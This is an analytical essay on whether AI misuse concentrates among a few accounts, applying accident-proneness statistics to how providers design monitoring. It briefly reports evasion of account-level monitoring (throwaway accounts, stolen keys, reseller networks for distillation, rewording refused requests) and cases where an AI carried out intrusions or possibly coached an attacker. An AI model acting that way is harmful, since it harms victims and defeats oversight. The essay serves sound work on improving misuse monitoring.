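# Whether AI misuse and incidents come mostly from a few users, and what monitoring should do about it

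## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Companies that offer AI systems, and employers whose staff use them, monitor that use to catch harm. How they monitor depends partly on who they think causes the harm. One widespread view is that a small share of users causes most of it, and that monitoring should concentrate on them. These users might be criminals writing malware or employees pasting customer records into a chatbot.

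In its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*, published in August 2026, the American internet security company Akamai attributes AI risk in companies to a concentrated group of heavy users rather than to the workforce as a whole. It advises security teams to identify these "power users" and monitor their prompts, uploads and downloads. When it announced the report, Akamai referred to "the 5% of high-risk employees". However, its evidence on individual employees is a count of conversations, which shows who uses AI most but not how many leaks or other harmful events each employee caused.

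*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, comes closer because it counts harmful items. It found that ten of the network's 30,528 accounts (about 0.03%) produced 20.5% of the 688,418 items it classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious, an average of about 14,000 items each. The other accounts produced nearly four fifths of the harmful items.

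If the claim is true, and the same users go on causing harm, the provider (the company that runs the AI system) can concentrate its monitoring on a few accounts. It can follow them for weeks, have staff read what they do, close the worst of them and leave other users mostly alone. If harm comes instead from many users who each cause a little, once, this plan fails, because reviewers spend their time on people who will do no further harm while most of next month's harm comes from accounts nobody is watching. Checking every message or conversation, whoever sends it, would then catch more. Changing the product to make harmful mistakes less likely might also prevent more harm than watching a few accounts.

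### What a provider can see

A provider's records group messages into sessions, and sessions into accounts. A session is one continuous conversation or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor). An account is the login or access key used for those sessions. The records don't show which people are behind the accounts. One person may have several accounts, and several people may share one.

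People routinely share an account when they reach the model through another company's product. An online shop may send all its customers' questions to the provider under a single key, so the provider sees one very busy account. The provider can reliably tell the customers apart only if the shop attaches a customer identifier to each request. Skim AI's *How to Prevent OpenAI API Bans From Your End Users*, a newsletter for companies that build on OpenAI's models, recommends doing this so that one customer's violations do not affect the whole application.

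One actor can also use many accounts. OpenAI described a malware operation it called ScopeCreep, whose operator signed up for ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses. The operator used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. If the work took forty conversations, a table of violations per account would show forty accounts with one violation each, and therefore no concentration, even though one actor committed all forty violations.

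Theft also breaks the link. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole an access key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity ran under the victim's key. Ordinary office use also splits a person's activity across accounts and providers. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), the source of Akamai's data, found that 47% of employees' AI conversations ran through personal identities rather than company ones, and that nearly 30% of users worked with more than one AI assistant. No single provider would see everything those users do.

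From here on, an event means one counted instance of misuse or one counted incident, a distinction the next part explains. A flag is a monitor's mark that an event may have occurred, and it can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, limits access to some of its models when signals of suspicious cybersecurity activity pass certain thresholds, and it warns developers that legitimate security research may occasionally be flagged.

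Ban counts are an even less direct measure of events. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for all bans, because most owners of banned accounts never appealed. Some of them may have had a good case, while others opened a new account. A ban also doesn't necessarily mean that someone caused harm, since Anthropic can close accounts for breaking its rules on which countries it serves.

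A claim that a small percentage of users caused most of the harm may be based on confirmed events, flags or bans, and readers have to find out which. The difference matters most when a company already watches some accounts more closely than others, because it will find more misuse in those accounts even if their owners behave like everyone else.

### Misuse, incidents and exposure

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. An incident is unintended harm, or a near miss, in which an AI system played a part. In early 2026, for example, news outlets reported that a US government official had put internal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency documents into a public AI tool during routine work. According to Akamai's account of the case, no attacker was involved, and the documents were sensitive but not classified.

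Other bodies use the word "incident" more broadly. In its public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD files deliberate attacks under "incident or hazard", as in the entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). Totals from such a database can therefore include misuse, and it is worth checking how much.

The distinction matters because intent makes repetition likely. A fraudster who obtains a usable phishing email has a reason to ask for another, and one who is refused has a reason to rephrase the request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported "recidivism" by a covert influence operation, probably of Russian origin. The official with the agency documents had no comparable motive to do it again. People do repeat mistakes, but for other reasons, such as a job that involves confidential files every day, a habit, or a badly designed tool.

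A monitor cannot observe intent directly, and the same text can come from a user who means harm or one who does not. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts banned by Anthropic, describes a hypothetical inexperienced user who plays with a coding agent and accidentally ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. Under the definitions above, this is a near miss and therefore an incident, but in the logs it could look much like preparation for an attack.

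Heavy use is another source of repetition. Exposure is how much a person uses the system, and so how many chances there are for an event. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred leaks something confidential, no matter who is typing. An employee with 300 conversations a year will leak about three times a year, and an employee with 20 about once in five years. The heavy user has fifteen times as many leaks without being more careless. LayerX's *AI Risk Isn’t Distributed Evenly. Neither Should Your Security Strategy Be* describes its power users as "not necessarily violating policy or behaving recklessly". In a case like this, singling out the heavy user gains less than it seems to, because reading any other 300 conversations in the company would also turn up about three leaks.

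The claim about careless users has a long history outside AI as the idea of accident-proneness, a supposed lasting personal tendency to have more accidents than others under the same exposure. The idea goes back to a study of British munitions workers published in 1919. It appealed to employers and insurers, who could hope to turn away accident-prone people. Researchers have disputed ever since whether a distinct and lasting tendency exists, and much of what they learned about misreading accident records applies directly to records of AI use.

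### Three questions inside one claim

Someone who argues that a few users cause most of the harm, and that monitoring should therefore follow them, has answered three questions together:

1. Did past events fall unevenly across users?
2. Do the same people have events again later?
3. Would acting on those people prevent much future harm?

A small share of users can account for every event even when no user has more than one. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, with one account each, and records 50 events in January, all from different users. Five percent of users then account for every event, but only because 50 events can't involve more than 50 users. Events spread at random would also involve 5% of users or fewer.

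In February there are 50 events again, and ten of them come from ten of the users who had one in January. The January group makes up 5% of all users but produced 20% of February's events, four times its share, so there is some recurrence. If the provider had banned all 50 users at the end of January, it would have prevented at most ten of February's 50 events and shut out 40 people who did nothing wrong in February. Whether a ban is justified depends on what the events were and how much a ban harms a blameless user. A warning or a closer look at the 50 accounts might be worthwhile even if a ban is not.

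Ten Moltbook accounts posted a fifth of the harmful items during the study period. This figure measures only how unevenly past harmful posts were spread across accounts. We would need data from a later period to know whether those accounts would have continued, and data from an actual removal to know whether removing them would have made the network safer.

"At most ten" is also optimistic, because people who lose an account can come back. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that, according to Anthropic, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. They bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and over other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000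 accounts at the same time. The same three companies were behind 16 million exchanges, yet closing accounts one by one did little to stop them. Determination makes deliberate misusers likely to repeat, but it also makes them hard to keep out, so strong recurrence does not by itself mean that action against individual accounts will work.

### Counting events and weighing harm

All of this gives every event equal weight. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the local secondary school. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarises a magazine article about what the magazine says are the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and raises the possibility that the chatbot coached the attacker. The magazine did not disclose its sources, so the chatbot's role is uncertain. If the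 account is right, one user's conversations contributed to more harm than many thousands of spam messages could cause.

A concentration figure can therefore refer to the number of events or the amount of harm, and different people may account for the largest share of each. In a year, a provider might record 4,999 spam messages, 2,000 of them from the same ten accounts, and one case of help with a violent attack. The ten spammers account for 40% of the 5,000 events. If the provider judges the attack to be as bad as 10,000 spam messages, and counts each spam message as one unit of harm, total harm is 14,999 units. The spammers then account for 13% of the harm and the attacker for 67%.

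Harm in this example is far more concentrated than events are, but the provider can do less with that knowledge. The attacker's account had no earlier events, so a ranking by past record would have missed it. The result also depends heavily on the weight of 10,000. That weight is a moral judgement, and another analyst could set it at a hundred or a million.

Guru and colleagues offer some evidence on how closely activity and danger are related among real misusers. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which added together the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. They also counted the different attack techniques each actor used the model for. The correlation between the technique count and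 the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so the count statistically accounts for about 7% of the variation in the scores.

The study counts each actor's techniques, not events, and its risk score measures how worrying a case is rather than how much damage followed. The only actor it describes as reaching the maximum score was an espionage group that had Claude carry out large parts of its intrusions without human direction. That group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several actors with low risk scores used more than 30. An analyst who ranked these accounts by technique count would have found the highest-scoring one among dozens of medium-risk cases.

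## Comparing a concentration figure with what chance alone would give

A reader can judge a figure such as "5% of users caused all the harm" only by comparing it with the figure that chance would have produced from the same number of users and events. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the event and the period. "Harm" has to become something countable, such as confirmed violations per account in March.
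2. Compute the top share. Rank the accounts by number of events, then work out what share of all events the top 1% hold, or how few accounts together hold half of them.
3. Compute the chance baseline, which is the same figure for an imaginary population in which every account has the same underlying event rate.
4. Compare the repeaters. Count the accounts with two or more events, and with three or more, and set these counts against the numbers that chance predicts.
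5. Vary the period. Repeat the calculation for a week, a month and a year.

Either a short formula or a simulation can give the baseline. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, simulated it for street crime in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. They randomly assigned each city's recorded crimes to its street segments, repeated this many times, and compared the average result with the real pattern.

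To estimate how concentrated flags would be by chance, an AI provider could assign each flag in its logs to a random account. It could also assign each flag to a random conversation, so that heavy users receive more flags in the simulation. If the real flags are still clearly more concentrated than in this second simulation, heavy use alone doesn't explain the concentration.

A 1956 example from Moore, quoted in Haight's *Accident Proneness* (2001), shows that a concentration figure depends on the length of the period it covers. In 1952 Great Britain had roughly 6 million licensed drivers, and some 200,000 vehicles were in accidents that injured someone. No more than 200,000 drivers can have had such an accident, so at most 4% of drivers (3.3% before Moore's rounding) had all of the year's injury accidents. In an average hour, 25 of the same drivers had one, so 0.0004% of drivers had all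 of that hour's injury accidents. (The quoted passage has 0.004% because of a misplaced decimal point.)

### Equal and unequal event rates

To compute the baseline, an analyst needs to know how many people would have no events, one event, two events and so on if everybody faced the same risk. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, worked this out for factory accidents. They divided the period into a very large number of intervals, each so short that nobody could have two accidents in it. Every worker had the same tiny chance of an accident in each interval, whatever had happened to her before. Adding up the intervals gives the Poisson distribution, in which the probability that a person has exactly i events is

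P(i) = m^i × e^(−m) / i!

Here m is the average number of events per person in the period, e is about 2.718, and i! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to i (0! counts as 1). The analyst needs only m, which is the number of events divided by the number of people.

Haight recounts that by the First World War, the Poisson distribution had fitted deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army, telephone traffic and much else, and statisticians treated it as the sign of pure randomness. Accidents in British munitions factories did not fit it. The table below covers 647 women who made six-inch shells between 13 February and 20 March 1918. The counts come from Greenwood and Woods, whose research began the debate about accident-proneness. Haight reprints them beside the predictions of two models.

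| Accidents | Women observed | Poisson (equal rates) | Negative binomial (unequal rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the two women in the last row had five accidents each, the total is 301 accidents, or 0.465 per woman. If all the women had faced equal risk, we would expect about 8 to have three or more. Instead, 26 did, and more women than expected had none.

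The top share looks more dramatic but is less informative. The 68 women with two or more accidents made up 10.5% of the group and had 56% of the accidents. If every woman had faced the same risk, the 10.5% with the most accidents would still have had about 43% under the Poisson distribution, so chance alone would have produced most of the apparent concentration.

Greenwood and Yule explained the misfit by keeping the Poisson distribution for each woman but letting the rate m differ from one woman to the next. They assumed that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities that can have a long tail of high values. They chose it for convenience and admitted that countless other skewed curves would also do. The mixture is called the negative binomial distribution. It has a second parameter, the shape k:

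P(0) = (k / (k + m))^k

P(i) = P(i − 1) × ((k + i − 1) / i) × (m / (k + m))

The second line gives P(1) from P(0), then P(2) from P(1), and so on. The average is still m, and k measures how alike people's rates are. When k is very large, everyone has nearly the same rate and the distribution is close to Poisson. When k is far below 1, most people have rates close to zero and a few have high ones. The variance of the counts is m under the Poisson distribution and m + m²/k under the negative binomial, so an analyst can estimate k from the mean and variance of the data. For the shell workers, the estimate is just under 1.

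Haight points out that a model with two adjustable parameters naturally fits better than a model with one, and considers the difference between the two fits too small to matter. That is fair for most rows of the table but hard to accept for the bottom, where 26 women had 28% of all accidents. If every woman had had the same accident rate, repeaters like these would have had about 8%.

A good negative binomial fit shows that the counts vary more than they would if everyone had the same rate. It doesn't show why, because the same distribution can arise when one accident changes the chance of the next.

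### Six years of California driving records

Five weeks is a short time to record accidents, but *Interpreting Accident Statistics* (Ferreira, 1971) uses six years of records for a random sample of 7,842 licensed California drivers. Officials and legislators were often told that a small fraction of drivers caused most accidents and that taking them off the road would greatly reduce the total. The usual evidence was a statistic such as "6% of drivers account for 45% of accidents", and Ferreira wanted to know how informative such statistics were.

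The records list every accident that drivers had to report to the state, meaning any that caused an injury or more than $100 in damage. About three quarters of car accidents involve at least two drivers, so one crash can appear in several people's records. The 3,877 "accidents" in the data are therefore counts of drivers' involvement in accidents.

| Accidents in six years | Drivers observed | Poisson (equal rates) | Negative binomial (k = 1.40) |
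|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,147 | 4,789 | 5,140 |
| 1 | 1,859 | 2,362 | 1,874 |
| 2 | 595 | 582 | 586 |
| 3 | 167 | 96 | 173 |
| 4 | 54 | 12 | 50 |
| 5 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 0 | 5 |

(Copies of the paper show 1,849 drivers with one accident, which leaves the column ten short of 7,842; 1,859 makes it add up.)

The Poisson distribution, which assumes equal rates, clearly fails, because it predicts 109 drivers with three or more accidents and there were 241. The negative binomial predicts 242. Ferreira also gives a chi-square statistic for each model, a measure of misfit that would be around 4 here if the model were right. It is 477 for the Poisson and 0.99 for the negative binomial. Both models predict almost the same number of drivers with exactly two accidents, so an analyst who looked only at those drivers would have missed the difference.

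The top shares differ much less from what chance would give. Over six years, 34.4% of the drivers had all the accidents, compared with 38.9% if all drivers had equal accident rates. Ferreira calculates that luck typically moves this percentage by about half a point in a sample of this size, so the 4.5-point gap is real but not very large. The worst 4% of drivers had a quarter of the accidents, compared with about 5.4% under equal rates. Over five years, 20% of drivers had three quarters of the accidents, 3.5 points below the equal-rates figure.

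In shorter periods even these gaps close. The two models give the following shares of drivers who have all the accidents:

| Period | Equal rates | Unequal rates (k = 1.40) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.9% | 7.7% | |
| 3 years | 21.9% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| 6 years | 38.9% | 34.5% | 34.4% |

Ferreira concludes that with one or two years of data, almost any assumption about how drivers differ would reproduce the observed shares. Most records available at the time covered three years or less.

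This is why "6% of drivers, 45% of accidents" misleads. At the California accident rate, the unluckiest 6% of equally risky drivers would have about 45% of the accidents recorded in two years. Comparing 45% with 6% wrongly assumes that such drivers would share their accidents evenly. The statistic that Ferreira quotes came from a survey and concerned families that had several accidents, so this calculation doesn't prove that chance produced it. But the two percentages alone are not evidence of bad drivers. Longer records wouldn't solve the problem, since even after 50 years, 32% of equally risky drivers would have half of all accidents.

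The fitted model also estimates how much drivers' underlying accident rates differed. About 7% of drivers had a rate of at least one accident every five years, and they would account for about 22% of accidents in the long run. Only 0.06% had a rate above one accident every two years, and they would account for 0.38% of accidents. Some drivers had several times the average risk, but the data were incompatible with a group of chronic repeaters responsible for more than 1 or 2% of accidents.

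The baseline is different when the analyst picks a group by something other than its record. Ferreira cites estimates that alcoholics were 6% of American drivers and that about a quarter of fatal accidents involved them. These drivers were not chosen for having had accidents, so if they were no riskier than others, their share would be close to 6% (somewhat more where a crash involves several drivers). The much larger actual share is good evidence of higher risk. Even so, roughly one in 500 alcoholic drivers had a fatal accident in a given year, based on about 6 million such drivers and 12,000 such accidents a year. Similarly, if accounts opened with temporary email addresses were 6% of a provider's accounts and drew 25% of its flags, ranking by past flags could not have created the difference.

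### A million accounts and 50,000 flags

Most AI accounts, like most drivers, have no event in a typical period. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and its monitor raises 50,000 flags in a month, all of them correct, for an average of 0.05 per account. The next table compares what the provider would find if all accounts had the same rate with what it would find if rates were strongly unequal (a negative binomial distribution with shape 0.1).

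| | Equal rates | Strongly unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with at least one flag | 48,800 (4.9%) | 39,700 (4.0%) |
| Accounts with two or more flags | 1,200 | 7,700 |
| Accounts with three or more flags | 20 | 1,900 |
| Share of flags on accounts with two or more | 5% | 36% |
| Share of flags on the top 1% of accounts | 22% | 41% |

In both cases, fewer than 5% of accounts were behind all the violations. In the first, the flagged accounts are no different from the rest, so the provider would gain nothing by tracking them into the next month. In the second, the riskiest 1% of accounts, ranked by their underlying rates, would produce about 23% of flags in the long run.

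We can distinguish the two cases by counting the accounts flagged more than once. Unequal rates produce more than six times as many accounts with two or more flags as equal rates do, and more than ninety times as many with three or more. Chance can't explain the difference, because with equal rates the number of accounts with two or more flags would typically vary by only about 35 from month to month.

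The share of flags held by the top 1% of accounts also differs, but it is easy to misread on its own. If the top 1% is 10,000 accounts and there are 50,000 flags, the group must hold at least 20% of them, which is its share when each account has only one flag. A share of 22% is therefore barely above the minimum, even though "1% of accounts caused 22% of violations" sounds like strong concentration.

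Anyone who knows the number of accounts, events and repeaters can make a rough check without software. When events are much rarer than accounts, equal rates produce about

events² / (2 × accounts)

accounts with two or more events. Here that is 50,000² / 2,000,000, or 1,250, close to the exact figure of 1,209. In the earlier example of 1,000 users and 50 events in January, it gives one or two repeaters, so the absence of any was unremarkable.

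Measuring over a longer period also helps distinguish equal rates from unequal ones. In one month, 4.9% of accounts have at least one flag if rates are equal, and 4.0% do if rates are strongly unequal. If the rates stay the same for a year, those shares rise to about 45% and 18%.

All of this assumes that each flag is a separate event. If a monitor judges each message by itself, one bad conversation can raise five flags, and an account with a single episode will look like a repeater. To count repeaters, an analyst should first merge flags from the same conversation or burst of activity into one event.

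### Why the usual measures exaggerate

Many studies summarise concentration with the Gini coefficient. It is the average difference in the number of events between two accounts, over all pairs, divided by twice the mean number of events per account. It is 0 when every account has the same number of events and close to 1 when one account has all of them.

When there are fewer events than accounts, some accounts must have none, so perfect equality is impossible. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) illustrates this with ten crimes in ten places, one in each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. Removing every second crime raises the coefficient to 0.5, although no place has become more attractive to criminals. In general, the coefficient can't fall below 1 minus the ratio of events to accounts. For a million accounts and 50,000 flags, the minimum is 0.95. The equal-rates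 case above has a coefficient of 0.95 and the strongly unequal case 0.97, so the coefficient barely distinguishes them.

Raw concentration figures can rank real cases in the wrong order. Prieto Curiel, González Ramírez and Bishop (2018), in *A novel rare event approach to measure the randomness and concentration*, studied accidents on nine roads out of Mexico City. The free road to Puebla had 49 accidents on 242 segments over two years, and its Gini coefficient of 0.82 was the highest of the nine. With so few accidents, the coefficient would have been about 0.80 even if no segment had more than one. When they estimated each segment's underlying accident rate and computed the coefficient from those rates, it fell to 0.022, the lowest of the nine. The risk was spread almost evenly along the road, and the raw coefficient was high because there were few accidents.

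Bernasco and Steenbeek propose a correction that compares the data with the most equal distribution possible instead of with perfect equality. When events are fewer than accounts, the corrected coefficient is

G' = (accounts / events) × (G − 1) + 1

where G is the ordinary Gini coefficient. When events are at least as numerous as accounts, G stays as it is. Their test data came from The Hague, which has 14,375 street segments. The ordinary coefficient was 0.86 for 7,135 assaults and 0.73 for 37,121 break-ins, so assaults seemed far more concentrated. The correction lowers the figure for assaults to 0.72 and leaves break-ins unchanged, which makes the two crimes about equally concentrated.

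In the million-account example, the corrected coefficient is 0.05 with equal rates and 0.34 with strongly unequal ones. It separates the two cases much better than the ordinary version, but it errs downward instead of upward, since the underlying rates in the unequal case have a Gini coefficient of 0.88. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues found the same downward error in simulations with few events, in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*.

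Mohler and colleagues' own method fits the negative binomial model's m and k to the counts, then takes the gamma distribution of rates that k implies. It computes the Gini coefficient or the top share from those rates instead of from the observed counts, which include many zeros. They tested this on 1,000 simulated places in which the riskiest 5% truly accounted for about 22% of events. The raw top share started near 100% and approached the true value only after several thousand events, while the corrected share was close after a few hundred.

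The method can fail when events trigger further events. In another simulation with the same true share of 22%, each event set off a short burst of others at the same place. With 5,000 events, the corrected estimate was 43%, and it fell to 20% only after the researchers separated the original events from the triggered ones. A person who rewords a refused request ten times in an hour would leave a similar burst in an AI provider's logs.

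Their results for Chicago also show why the minimum is worth checking. They report that the top 5% of the city's grid cells held about 35% of a year's homicides by raw count and about 15% after correction. But 5% of 6,524 cells is 326 cells, and the data contain about 524 homicides a year, so the raw share must be at least 62%, even if no cell had more than one homicide. The published percentages probably describe fewer cells than the top 5%.

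Some researchers use a simpler remedy and leave out all units without events, but Chalfin and colleagues show that this isn't enough. They assigned 1,000 crimes at random to 1,000 street segments, and half of the crimes fell on 20% of the segments. After they dropped the segments without crime, half of the crimes still fell on 34% of the remaining segments, whereas an even spread would put half of them on 50%. The problem fades only as events become plentiful. With ten crimes per segment, 37% of all segments held half of the crimes, and the share came near 50% only at about a thousand crimes per segment.

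The Moltbook figures from *Form Without Function* are easier to interpret because harmful items outnumbered accounts by about 23 to one. If all accounts had posted harmful items at the same rate, the top ten would have had a little over 40 each, together about 0.06% of the total. They actually posted a fifth. Chance can't produce a gap of that size, but very heavy posting might. Randomly reassigning the harmful labels across all posts, including harmless ones, would show how much of the gap heavy posting explains.

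## Finding out why the same users recur

Once a provider knows that some accounts have more repeat events than chance predicts, it has to work out why. There are at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own test.

| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accident-proneness: a lasting personal difference in risk under the same exposure | A careless employee leaks confidential text at twice the usual rate, year after year | Correlate the same people's event rates in two separate periods |
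| Contagion: one event changes the chance of the next | An AI agent leaves a faulty script behind, and later runs trip over it | Look at the timing of events |
| Unequal exposure | An employee has ten times as many conversations as a colleague, and ten times as many leaks | Compare events per conversation |
| Unequal scrutiny | Staff read everything a flagged account sends, and so find more | Check flagged and unflagged accounts in the same way |

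Accident researchers usually had to choose between these explanations without the records of use and exact event times that an AI provider can keep.

### The case for accident-proneness

Newbold (1927) recounts in *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents* that Greenwood and Yule compared three possible explanations for accidents among munitions workers: every woman had the same chance of an accident, one accident changed a woman's chance of another, or each woman had her own constant rate. The second possibility, contagion, was too cumbersome to compute in its general form, so they tried a version in which the chance changes only after the first accident. This version matched some of the data fairly well, but unequal rates did better and gave reasonable fits for 14 groups of women.

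Greenwood and Woods also compared the same women's accidents in two consecutive three-month periods and found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7. They concluded that repeated accidents under uniform conditions were "an affair of personality". In *Accident Proneness*, a 1993 research review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rodgers and Blanchard object that Greenwood and Woods had not studied anyone's personality.

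Newbold repeated the work on a larger scale. Factories in several industries gave her records of every injury treated, however slight, over periods of three months to two years. The records covered 16,188 accidents among 8,962 workers, in 39 groups of people doing similar jobs. With one small exception, every group had more people with no accidents and more people with several than expected by chance. She could compare two periods for 11 of the groups, and in nine of them the correlation between workers' accident counts in the two periods was between 0.2 and 0.6.

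Newbold recognized that a worker's estimated rate combines a personal tendency with any constant danger in the job, such as a worse machine, and that counts of work accidents alone can't separate the two. She therefore looked at accidents outside work. At one factory the ambulance room also treated injuries from home, and in all four groups there, workers with more home accidents also had more factory accidents, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3. A worse machine can't explain that link, but a habit of going to the ambulance room might, since both counts depended on workers going there. Newbold had considered the same objection to a link between accidents and minor illnesses. She doubted that it fully explained that link, which was strongest in the factory that was strictest about punishing people for not reporting small injuries.

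Two psychologists, Eric Farmer and E. G. Chambers, meanwhile tried to identify accident-prone workers in advance by testing about 650 sweet packers, dockyard apprentices and air force apprentices. The individual tests that were consistently related to accidents had correlations of only about 0.11. When they combined the best tests, men who scored below average had 48% more accidents than men who scored above it. Newbold calculated that if accident rates varied as much as they typically did in her factories, a perfect test would have produced two groups with a nearly fivefold difference in accidents.

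Farmer and Chambers later became much more confident. In 1939 they published a five-year study of 128 bus drivers. According to Rodgers and Blanchard, none of the correlations between their tests and accidents was statistically significant. Farmer and Chambers then compared the accidents of drivers who scored in the best and worst quarters on a coordination test, and found significant differences in three of the five years. On this basis they announced that accident-proneness was "no longer a theory but an established fact". They also asserted that testing applicants would reduce accidents, but did not try it. They did not adequately document whether the drivers they compared had driven the same amount in similar conditions.

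By then the idea had spread beyond research. Haight quotes a 1938 US House of Representatives document that describes a small group of drivers as "definitely accident prone" and says that one half of a driver's record can predict the other half.

### The critics

In 1951, Arbous and Kerrich reviewed this literature in *Accident statistics and the concept of accident-proneness* and found careless reporting and bad logic in much of it. They admired Greenwood, Yule and Newbold, but blamed Farmer and Chambers for the habit of treating accident-proneness as proven. They expected removing people with bad records to have little or no effect on later accident totals. But they did not deny that some individuals might be accident-prone, and thought the idea might still help a clinician dealing with a particular person.

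A year later, A. M. Adelstein published a study of shunters on the South African railways, the men who couple and sort wagons. He chose them because the job was dangerous enough to produce many accidents (1,452 over eleven years) and conditions were fairly similar for everyone. Haight reports that chance could explain the injuries in the first five years. Evidence of unequal risk was stronger among the 122 men he could follow for all eleven years, but correlations between periods were small. Adelstein found no correlation between injuries at work and at home, which contradicts Newbold's result, and no good evidence that men repeated the same kind of accident.

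Adelstein also took the shunters who had the most accidents in their first year and followed them for the next three years. Their average accident rate in those three years did not differ significantly from that of the other men, so dismissing them after the first year would have done little to reduce the railway's accidents.

Webb (1955), in *The Illusive Phenomena in Accident Proneness*, reports on 17,952 US Air Force pilots who had 7,288 accidents in eight years. If all of them had faced the same risk, about 148 would have had three or more accidents, but 344 did. To see whether the same pilots kept having accidents, Webb counted each pilot's accidents on odd-numbered and even-numbered days and found a correlation of 0.107 between the two counts. This split keeps conditions much the same in both halves, but it can't show that a difference between pilots lasted, because a pilot who had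 one bad year would have accidents on both odd and even days.

Webb then narrowed the comparison to pilots in more similar circumstances, and the excess over chance shrank. It disappeared for training accidents, where pilots were most alike in age, training, flying time and type of aircraft. It also disappeared for selected groups of jet accidents. This suggests that some of the apparent proneness came from differences in which aircraft the pilots flew and how much they flew.

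A random-looking pattern doesn't prove that everyone in a group is equally prone to accidents, because small groups with few accidents can look random even if their members differ. In Newbold's example, the 1922 sickness claims of 134 miners from one pit matched the Poisson distribution exactly, with 103 miners making no claims, 27 making one and four making two. She was still confident that following the miners for longer would have shown differences between them. The same caution applies to Adelstein's first five years.

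### Contagion can produce the same counts

In 1941 the statistician J. O. Irwin proved that contagion can lead to a negative binomial distribution too. Suppose that everybody starts with the same event rate a, and that each event adds b to that person's rate from then on. After time T, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with

shape = a / b

mean = (a / b) × (e^(bT) − 1)

The model of lasting differences fits the six-year accident counts of the California drivers in Ferreira's study, with shape 1.40 and an average of 0.0822 accidents a year. In a second model, all drivers start with the same rate of 0.0704 accidents a year, and each accident adds 0.0503 to a driver's own rate, perhaps by making the driver nervous. The two models predict exactly the same number of drivers with no accidents, one accident, two accidents and so on, so the six-year totals can't show which is right.

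The dates of the accidents could show whether drivers have lasting differences in risk or become riskier after each accident. If the differences are lasting, the group has about 0.082 accidents per driver every year. Under this form of contagion, the rate climbs from 0.072 in the first year to 0.093 in the sixth, because each accident makes a driver riskier. If the effect of an accident wears off quickly, accidents come in bursts instead.

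*Covariate Models for Accident Data* (MacKenzie, 1985) therefore recommends modelling the time to each person's first, second and later accidents, along with what is known about the person and the surroundings, rather than only the total. But timing isn't always enough either. *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (Bates and Neyman, 1952) identifies a model by the mathematician George Pólya as the main rival explanation. In this model, the chance of an accident depends on both previous accidents and time at risk. If the effect of past accidents fades at just the right rate, the model produces the same counts and timing as lasting differences between people would. An analyst would then need outside evidence, such as a trait measured before anyone had an accident.

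Venezian's *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* uses the timing of accidents to test whether drivers' risks stay constant relative to one another. If they do, a driver with two accidents in two years should have one in each year about half the time. In North Carolina, 4,007 drivers aged 21 had two accidents in two years. About 2,001 of them should have had one in each year, but only 1,767 did, so too many had both in the same year for their relative risks to have been constant. Older drivers' records there also contradicted constant relative risks. In a smaller sample of 54,165 California drivers, chance could explain the departure from constant relative risks.

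Short-lived contagion or a year in a delivery job could cause such bunching, and in either case risk changes over time. The North Carolina data fit a variable tendency better than the permanent one that many people mean by "accident-prone". Cresswell and Froggatt (1962) make this distinction in the title of *Accident proneness, or variable accident tendency?*

Timing is the easiest of these tests to run on AI logs, because every conversation has a time stamp. An analyst can shuffle each account's events among its conversations, then compare the gaps between the shuffled events with the gaps between the real ones. If the real events are much closer together, they come in bursts, and the account's total makes another event next month look more likely than it is.

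### Exposure and scrutiny

Venezian points out that if all drivers were equally safe per mile but drove different distances, their accident counts could look the same as if they drove equal distances but differed in skill. Taking a dangerous driver off the road prevents accidents, but if a high-mileage driver is removed, someone else may have to drive those miles at a similar risk per mile. Likewise, if a company closes the account of its busiest AI user, a colleague may take over the work and leak just as much.

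Dividing each user's events by their use, for example leaks by conversations, is a fair test only if a conversation carries roughly the same risk for everyone. Webb notes that air forces often give their best pilots the hardest assignments, so a good pilot may have more accidents per flight than a mediocre one. A company might likewise give its most sensitive documents to its most careful lawyer. Comparing people who do similar tasks reduces this problem.

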